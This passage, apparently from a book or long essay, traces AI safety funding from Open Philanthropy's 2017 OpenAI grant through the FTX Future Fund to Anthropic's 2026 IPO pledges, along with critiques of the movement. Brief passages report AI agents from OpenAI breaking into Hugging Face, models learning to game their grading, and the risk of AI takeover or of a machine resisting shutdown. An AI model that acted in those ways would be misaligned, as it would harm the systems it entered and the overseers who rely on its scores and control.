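In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, 60 times as much as it had just given MIRI. OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that its staff proposed a broader partnership instead. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

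Open Philanthropy's staff said they mainly wanted the partnership. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, the laboratories building it would matter far more than institutes that only studied the risks, and they considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two most important laboratories. A seat on the board would let Karnofsky encourage safety research, learn how AI was progressing, and introduce OpenAI's staff to groups such as Bostrom's. Open Philanthropy's staff had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for sharing its technology as widely as possible, but thought OpenAI had since become more cautious.

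Ben Hoffman, the blogger who had argued that OpenAI made humanity less safe, thought that Open Philanthropy had made a bad bargain. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the $30 million grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. His calculation fits a figure in the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which put the funder's AI safety grants by that October at around $7.5 million. Hoffman assumed that the money meant little to a laboratory whose founders had announced $1 billion in funding. In his view, the main benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement that presented it to other people concerned about AI as a responsible place to work.

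Hoffman was probably wrong about the money. According to OpenAI's later account of its finances, donors gave the nonprofit about $135 million in all, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of that. This strengthens another of his objections, because the grant paid for a substantial share of the research that was speeding up AI.

In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy does not mention that the grant might bring dangerous AI closer. Three years later, its staff were treating the effect of faster progress as an open question. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, in a passage Berger and Oehlsen quote, that faster progress might improve politics through economic growth, or might leave less time to make the technology safe.

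Whether the OpenAI grant raised or lowered the danger from AI matters much more than the size of its effect. If AI had a 5% chance of killing all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss would be 375 million lives. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 6,000 people with the grant's $30 million. To do as much good, the grant would have to reduce the danger by only one part in 62,500. If it increased the danger by the same fraction, the expected loss would grow by 6,000 lives. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the case for the grant depends on whether gaining influence over OpenAI reduced the danger by more than helping OpenAI increased it.

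Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, but outsiders cannot tell what would have happened without him. OpenAI employed some of the best-known safety researchers in those years, including Amodei and Christiano, though both had joined before the partnership could have attracted them. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could accept investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. After that, $10 million a year from a charity gave OpenAI's leaders little reason to listen. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, so whatever influence Karnofsky had and any harm the grant did both matter more.

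The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but the conflict of interest remained. The staff had relied largely on their technical advisers' opinions when they identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories, and had consulted the advisers about the grant. Amodei had also helped with the 10% forecast, the Future of Life Institute's competition and the review of MIRI. He may have been right each time, but Open Philanthropy had worried about an echo chamber and was still depending on very few people.

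### Students, universities and the growing total

Most of Open Philanthropy's other AI grants went towards finding and training people. It funded fellowships for doctoral students, with $2.325 million for the 2019 class, $2.3 million for 2020 and $1 million for 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. In 2018 it gave MIRI $150,000 for programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and retrain, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. It supported Percy Liang's research at Stanford from 2017 and added $1.5 million over three years in 2021. The reasons, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, were to speed up technical work and create a "pipeline" of younger researchers.

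In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years, more than it had given OpenAI, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises the American government on AI and other technologies. The center's first director was Jason Matheny, who in 2007 had calculated the cost of defending humanity against asteroids.

The main grants to particular groups differed greatly in size:

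| Year | Recipient | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Russell's centre, Berkeley | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | Georgetown centre | $55 million | $11 million |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | $1.3 million |
| 2021 | Russell's centre, Berkeley | $12 million | $2.4 million |
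| 2021 | Liang's research, Stanford | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed about the danger and about how to reduce it. This was a reasonable hedge when so little was known about what would work, and it applied Karnofsky's argument for diversifying within a single cause. But the money was spread unevenly, with OpenAI and the Georgetown centre together receiving more than three-quarters of the total in the table.

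Open Philanthropy's annual totals varied widely because it counted each multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. It gave the Future of Life Institute almost $1.2 million in 2015 and about $6.3 million more to AI work by October 2016, a small part of the $100 million or more that Open Philanthropy (2017) reported giving in 2016, not counting Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts to GiveWell's top charities. In 2017 the grants to OpenAI and MIRI alone came to $33.75 million, and in 2019 the Georgetown grant was far larger than the rest. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical study of the grants database, calculates a trend that implies an average of about $31 million a year from 2015 to 2021, or roughly $216 million in total in 2020 prices.

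In January 2021, a Metaculus user asked forecasters to predict how much Open Philanthropy would give to AI work that year (*How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area*, tetraspace, 2021). Their combined forecast was $50.3 million. The actual total was $64.1 million, about 54 times what the Future of Life Institute had received in 2015.

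## Who has paid for the cause since 2022

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for much of the AI safety work of the late 2010s with their Facebook fortune. In 2022 a cryptocurrency fortune briefly seemed likely to provide even more money. Since then the movement has come to depend on people who own shares in AI companies. The most important of these companies is Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees.

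### The FTX Future Fund

In 2012 William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics student at MIT, to earn as much as he could and give it away. Bankman-Fried became a trader, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by early 2022 was worth more than $20 billion on paper. On 28 February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year, which was more than Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2021, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

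By the end of June the staff had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Roughly $31 million of this went through more than 100 "regrantors", who each received a budget and could recommend grants from it. By September the total was about $160 million, spread over AI, pandemics, effective altruism and other subjects. That month the staff also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change their minds about AI. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 15% if people built artificial general intelligence by 2070.

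FTX collapsed before the staff could award the main prizes. In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them all because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use billions of dollars of the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

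Some grantees had planned around money that never came, and others had received money that arguably belonged to FTX's customers. A bankrupt firm's administrators can sometimes reclaim gifts it made before it failed, because it got nothing in return for them. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's lawyers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead, but paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much it could afford.

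Bankman-Fried had also put about $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic, for a stake of around 8%. The administrators sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers. Even if later share issues had diluted it to 2%, the stake would have been worth $30 billion when Anthropic went public in 2026.

The fraud bears on the judgement of the people who had vouched for Bankman-Fried, but not on whether AI is dangerous. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about him years earlier. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the Future Fund itself. In their defence, professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud.

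Critics also blamed the movement's reasoning, and they had a good example. In a March 2022 interview, Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats. After ten rounds of double or nothing:

- Expected value: (2 × 0.51)¹⁰ = 1.22 Earths
- Chance that anything is left: 0.51¹⁰ = 0.12%

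Most effective altruists would refuse this bet, and MacAskill pointed out that he had written against doing harm for a greater good. But the movement had spent years teaching people to distrust their reluctance to gamble, and its best-known donor took that teaching too far. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) describes the movement's ideas as "rebounding" in technology circles. Alexander Berger, who runs what used to be Open Philanthropy, still says the label "effective altruist" has "a lot of baggage".

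### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Jaan Tallinn had tied his giving to cryptocurrency in a safer way. In 2020 he promised to give away, each year through 2024, at least the value of 20,000 units of ether at that year's lowest price. The pledge came to $23.8 million in 2023 and $42 million in 2024, and he exceeded it both times, giving about $44 million and $51 million.

Much of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has an unusual method of choosing grants. Several evaluators each estimate how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant. Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns giving small amounts to the applicant each thinks would use the money best, and the donors review the results before deciding. The evaluators therefore estimate the value of the marginal donation directly, as Anna Salamon had tried to do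 for the Singularity Institute in 2009, though their estimates are still judgements. The team behind LessWrong has since built Lightcone Commons, a website where several donors can share evaluators and split the cost of a grant. Donors there "commit nothing in advance", which is convenient for them but less convenient for a charity trying to hire.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute holdings in a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu that were worth about $665 million on paper at the time. Governments also began to pay. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a team to test advanced AI, more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI work in 2021.

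Open Philanthropy was slower to increase its technical grants than its reputation suggests. Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding counted about $46 million from it in 2023. Peter Favaloro, who made some of these grants, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. He added that his team had looked for projects it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to start. Money was therefore not the only constraint, as 80,000 Hours had also reported in 2017. In 2025 Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research* and set out to spend about $40 million in five months.

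On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its staff had worked mainly for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and outsiders thought the two organizations were the same. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it now wanted to advise anyone giving more than $250,000 a year. Donors could join a fund for a particular cause or ask for a list of grants chosen to suit them. Many wealthy people could still give much more, since by its account only a quarter of the richest American billionaires have given away at least 5% of their fortunes.

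Depending on a single couple had also caused problems. In 2024 Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, stopped funding several smaller subjects, including the welfare of wild animals and of digital minds, and the people working on them had few other funders.

The word "open" no longer fitted either. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), staff once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but found this too hard to keep up as the organisation grew. Each fund now displays selected grants, which replaces the central database. This is a loss, because outsiders used the database to add up the organisation's spending on AI.

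*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. These totals cover every cause. In the two years before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, outside donors gave more than $300 million on its advice, most of it to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the organisation was on course to give away $2 billion that year.

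### Pledged, sellable and given

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. They would keep the other 20%, an average of $4 billion each.

In October, Anthropic separately announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that, if stockholders approved, 5% of the company's shares would go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could increase the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

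This promise is fairly loose, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns and the law does not require it to give away any particular share of its assets each year. Anthropic says this form gives it more flexibility, for example to pay people directly if they lose their jobs to AI, and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. But three days after the announcement it had not disclosed who would run the fund or who would benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). According to the same report, the fund and all earlier pledges total roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, or $300 billion at the listing price. Subtracting the fund and the co-founders' pledge leaves about $110 billion in pledges from everyone else.

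Much of that money comes from employees. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) describes how Anthropic matched early employees' donations at three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million in shares added $4 million to charitable funds. About half the staff take part in donation matching. The extra shares depend on the employee's donation, and other shareholders bear the cost. Peter Thiel, by contrast, might have given the Singularity Institute the same money without any donations to match.

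It is less clear how freely some employees made their pledges. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. The former employee was unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns its shares. At the end of 2025 they were worth $140.2 billion, and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the richest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. It has since sped up its giving. It approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had already paid out several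 hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the foundation's tax filing.

| Money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Promised |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Planned, under the company's ownership |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company matches | about $110 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring |
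| OpenAI Foundation's holdings | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Owned by a charity, mostly unspent |
| OpenAI Foundation's recent grants | $1 billion | Approved, and partly paid |
| Coefficient Giving's grants | about $2 billion in 2026 | Being paid |

Even a completed gift may take years to reach anyone who needs it. American donors can put shares in a "donor-advised fund", claim the tax deduction at once, and choose the charities later. In a July debate recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich called these funds "a scandal" because nothing forces donors to empty them. Berger was less worried because he thought they pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average doesn't show which accounts people leave untouched for life.

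Their disagreement matters a great deal to charities. Berger estimated that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors had about $400 billion between them, at the valuations of the time. The amount that charities would receive each year depends on how fast donors spend it:

- 1.5%, the top of Reich's range for what wealthy people usually give: $6 billion
- 5%, the minimum for a private foundation: $20 billion
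- 10%, the rate that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed in a widely read essay: $40 billion

The largest of these is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving. Reich thought that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give quickly, if they believe what they say.

### Where the money may go

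People who got rich from AI may become some of the largest donors to the poor, though in 2015 Dylan Matthews worried that AI was drawing effective altruists away from this cause. Peter Singer told Pollard that the potential donations were a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stockpiling $15 mobile phones so that it can enrol more people.

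Animal charities have already received some of the new money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations to help farm animals, and other donors gave enough to use the full match in under two days. His campaign raised $2.3 million in total, according to Fortune (2026). He and Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, also held dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming.

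Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" among its first three programmes, alongside medical research, and describes it as practical technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. That could include preventing extinction, but also much that Bostrom would not have counted as reducing existential risk.

More money would weaken one of the original reasons for choosing the cause. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would have $4 billion a year, about what the world spends on malaria. If doubling that amount still removed 1% of the risk, a donor who puts the danger at 10% would pay about $500 per expected life saved. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' much lower estimate would no longer have a reason to prefer funding AI safety to fighting malaria, unless they also counted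 future generations.

### Funders who own the companies

Donors to AI safety want someone to check whether AI companies are behaving responsibly, but many of them will have more to give if those companies prosper. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested early. In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. This addresses the suspicion of greed, but the amount the nonprofit can spend still depends on how well Anthropic does.

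The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 have also grown closer. Holden Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025, after Berger had taken over as chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Anthropic announced a trust that would choose some of its directors, and the first trustees included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny. Trustees may not own shares in the company, but they came from the same small group that had advised Open Philanthropy and received grants from it.

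Redwood Research shows why the arrangement is hard to avoid. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the break-in, including Redwood, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next wave of such grants depends on how much the companies are worth.

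This can affect an evaluator's work even if no donor gives an order. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price cuts the value of the co-founders' pledge by $1.1 billion, about 30 times Redwood's grant. An evaluator who knows this may hesitate to publish a finding that would alarm investors, or may choose a less sensitive subject. Donors may also prefer evaluators who share their view that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. These are reasons to expect bias, but nobody has shown that it affected Redwood's work. Redwood was examining OpenAI, so a donor with Anthropic shares might even have welcomed unfavorable findings.

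Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not have the same personal stake in the two companies' rivalry. He argued more persuasively that companies should not regulate themselves, that governments move slowly and struggle to keep expert staff, and that work like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right about that, and it justifies taking the money, but the evaluators still depend on it. To be independent, they would need donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere, or public funding that companies cannot withdraw.

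Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a charity with ten donors gains little protection if all ten own shares in the same two companies.

Grantmakers themselves have begun to worry about this. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had asked Anthropic's model Claude, which estimated 10%, but that person thought the true figure might be higher. A fall that large would shrink Anthropic's $300 billion of commitments to $60 billion. Chen suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed as well, so the movement's older donors might be unable to step in as Open Philanthropy did after FTX failed.

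Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety is worth less if AI has stalled. This is partly right, and effective altruists use the term "mission hedging" for investing in a dangerous industry so as to have the most money when the danger is greatest. But share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving, for instance if cheaper rivals take the profits or, in Chen's example, a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. Most of the money would then be gone while the risk remained. Donors who can already sell could guard against this by selling shares and making grants now, though many of Anthropic's employees will have to wait until spring. Berger also recommends selling and giving now, but because the best opportunities may be harder to find once everyone else's money arrives.

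## Critics of the movement and its change of argument since 2022

In 2003 Bostrom asked philanthropists to think about the vast numbers of people who might one day live around other stars, but by 2023 campaigners were talking mostly about people already alive. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone try an advanced AI system. Warnings that had once reached a few thousand blog readers made front pages, and the movement's critics multiplied at the same time.

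### One sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three co-founders of Anthropic besides Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

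Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2015 letter on keeping AI beneficial, which did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun signed that letter but not the 2023 statement. The single-sentence 2023 statement gave no probability, date or remedy, and did not mention future generations. It also asked for less than Bostrom, who had put existential risk above every other cause, because the signatories only wanted AI to be one priority among several. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was well chosen, because governments already spend money on both without estimating how many people might live in the future.

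By late 2026 some of the warnings concerned the next few years, so a listener could find them alarming without holding any view about unborn people. That November Paul Christiano, who had once helped MIRI with mathematical logic and later pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" ("'Sock puppets'", Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that companies reward their models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

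Speeches like Christiano's are more like the atomic scientists' campaigns of the 1940s than like Bostrom's papers. People who built a technology are warning the public that it could kill them, without using moral philosophy to make the case.

Longtermism was never strictly necessary for the conclusion. Anna Salamon counted only living people when she arrived at eight lives per dollar in 2009, and Karnofsky left future generations out of his case for AI in 2016. Beard and Torres note that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, or even allowing it, though most treat it as a lesser wrong than utilitarians do. Suppose that somebody can lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, which would be a thousandth of a 10% risk. Counting only people alive now, the most that each of these should pay is:

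- A donor who could otherwise save lives at $5,000 each: 8 billion people × 1/10,000 × $5,000 = $4 billion
- The American government, counting only Americans and valuing each life at $9.1 million: 340 million people × 1/10,000 × $9.1 million = $309 billion

But the reduction in risk in Bostrom's 2013 example is far smaller. His figures make it worth $500 billion, while a donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today would value it at 80 lives, or $400,000. Longtermism therefore mattered most when the movement was small and could claim only a tiny effect on a danger that most people thought was far off. Supporters needed the argument less as they raised their estimates of the risk and came to expect the danger sooner.

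Whether campaigners count future generations still affects what they should ask for. Bostrom showed in 2026 that if only living people count, and superintelligence could cure ageing, people alive today should accept a very high risk of death to get it soon. The indefinite worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wants is much easier to defend on behalf of future generations. Campaigners who want a long pause for the sake of the living have to doubt that AI would lengthen lives so much, or argue that people care about more than their own life expectancy.

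The simpler argument has also had little effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not led people to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### Transhumanism and eugenics

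Some critics think the new wording hides an old ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Émile Torres is a philosopher who once shared many of the movement's views. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of ideas. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

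The transhumanist part of this history is beyond dispute. Yudkowsky and Bostrom met their first allies on the Extropians list, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk included failing to become posthuman. There is also evidence for the link with eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, among its possible crunches, though he expected other developments to overtake it. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated the email.

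This gives donors some evidence about the attitudes of one of the movement's founders, and a reason to scrutinise conclusions that happen to favour the rich, such as Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries. It has little bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. Stuart Russell argues that it would, and his argument doesn't depend on any interest in transhumanism.

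The claim about people working today is also hard to test. Globaia, an organisation that has turned the paper into a reference chart, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. If people can carry on an ideology without holding its beliefs or knowing about it, it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone is not carrying it on.

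Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they blame these ideas for the race to build AGI. People in the movement helped DeepMind find an investor, and later helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru and Torres end the paper by urging researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety tests. Yudkowsky, whom they hold partly responsible for the race, had called for a ban on large training runs the year before.

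### Forums, prizes and half a billion dollars

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton focused on how the movement's beliefs spread. In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), they examined four of the movement's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to an announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of deciding what is true.

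One study gives the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' career advice and takes a job building language models. The student then learns about safety from papers posted on the same forums. No one outside the community has to approve of the work at any point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that identified close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

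Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study only this group in depth, so their ethnography can show how it works but not that it is unusually closed. Physicists also have their own jargon, prizes and job networks. Other evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy relied for years on a few technical advisers who were also Karnofsky's friends. But LessWrong's readers gave Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute a serious hearing in 2012, and the FTX Future Fund offered prizes to anyone who could change its staff's minds about AI, though the staff themselves would have judged whether anyone had succeeded.

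Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who left academia avoided its drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to remedy this with a code requiring researchers to document their work and publish the materials behind it, so that outsiders can check them. The code would help with experiments on existing models, but less with a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, because a forecaster can publish every step of the reasoning and still have guessed the inputs.

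Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, focuses more on money. She argued in late 2023 that effective altruists had spent about half a billion dollars on the institutes, fellowships and campaigns that spread fear of extinction from AI, and that they had manufactured much of the alarm. Her total is plausible, given what Open Philanthropy and other funders had granted by then. Politico reported in October 2023 that a group funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

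Money helped the movement to be heard by paying for more institutes for reporters to ring and more trained staff for politicians to hire. But I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge described the danger before anybody was paying people to worry about it, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The AI industry also had far more to spend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites an estimate that investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023. The movement's half a billion dollars, spread over about a decade, is about 2% of that one year's investment, so money alone doesn't explain why so many people have heard of the risk.

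### Whose future, and who decides

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from within in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism and has few supporters outside the field. They thought its supporters relied too much on speculative forecasts, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks all of humanity should take. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might end from the question of what its future should be like, and to involve far more people in both.

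That separation is difficult. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that loses "a large fraction of expected value", and anyone who uses this definition has to decide what is valuable before identifying any risks. Cremer also reported that colleagues had warned her and her co-author that the paper might lose them and their institutions funding. Beard and Torres likewise raise the possibility that critics may have censored themselves for fear of losing funding. Nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write, but the fear was reasonable in a field with one dominant funder.

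Beard and Torres place this dispute in a longer history of existential risk research. The first wave, from about 2002, was Bostrom's and had transhumanist aims. The second arrived with effective altruism after 2009, brought most of the money, and added longtermism, cause ranking and a habit of quantifying beliefs. Beard and Torres suggest that its members favoured AI largely because it was neglected and money could help, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely catastrophe. That may have been true of some donors, though Ord rated AI the largest risk by a wide margin.

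The third wave is closer to what Cremer and Kemp wanted. Its researchers come from fields such as ecology and disaster studies, hold a variety of moral views, and doubt that catastrophes have a single cause. In 2014 Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Itsuki Handoh, who models the Earth's systems, proposed asking how much change human societies can absorb and at what point that ability would probably fail. A researcher taking this approach would study both the goals a superintelligence might have and what makes societies vulnerable to AI, such as running power grids and armies on software.

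The public case for AI risk since 2022 does not belong to any of these waves. Campaigners' arguments no longer depend on Bostrom's values, so much of the first objection in *Democratising Risk* no longer applies. But they still trace a disaster back to a single cause, as he did, and a small number of people still choose which work gets funded. Open Philanthropy's policy of dividing money among worldviews allowed for different values, but the same few people decided which worldviews deserved a share.

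### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The present risks such critics mean are biased decisions about jobs or loans, false information, fake pornographic images and the loss of privacy. *Time* describes Gebru's research on the poorly paid workers, many in poor countries, on whom technology companies depend.

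Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct the argument in two steps:

1. Talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now.

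They find too little evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. They also question the second step, because extra investment could pay for work on present problems too. These are fair criticisms of the argument as it stands, but there could still be a distraction that nobody has proved.

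Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

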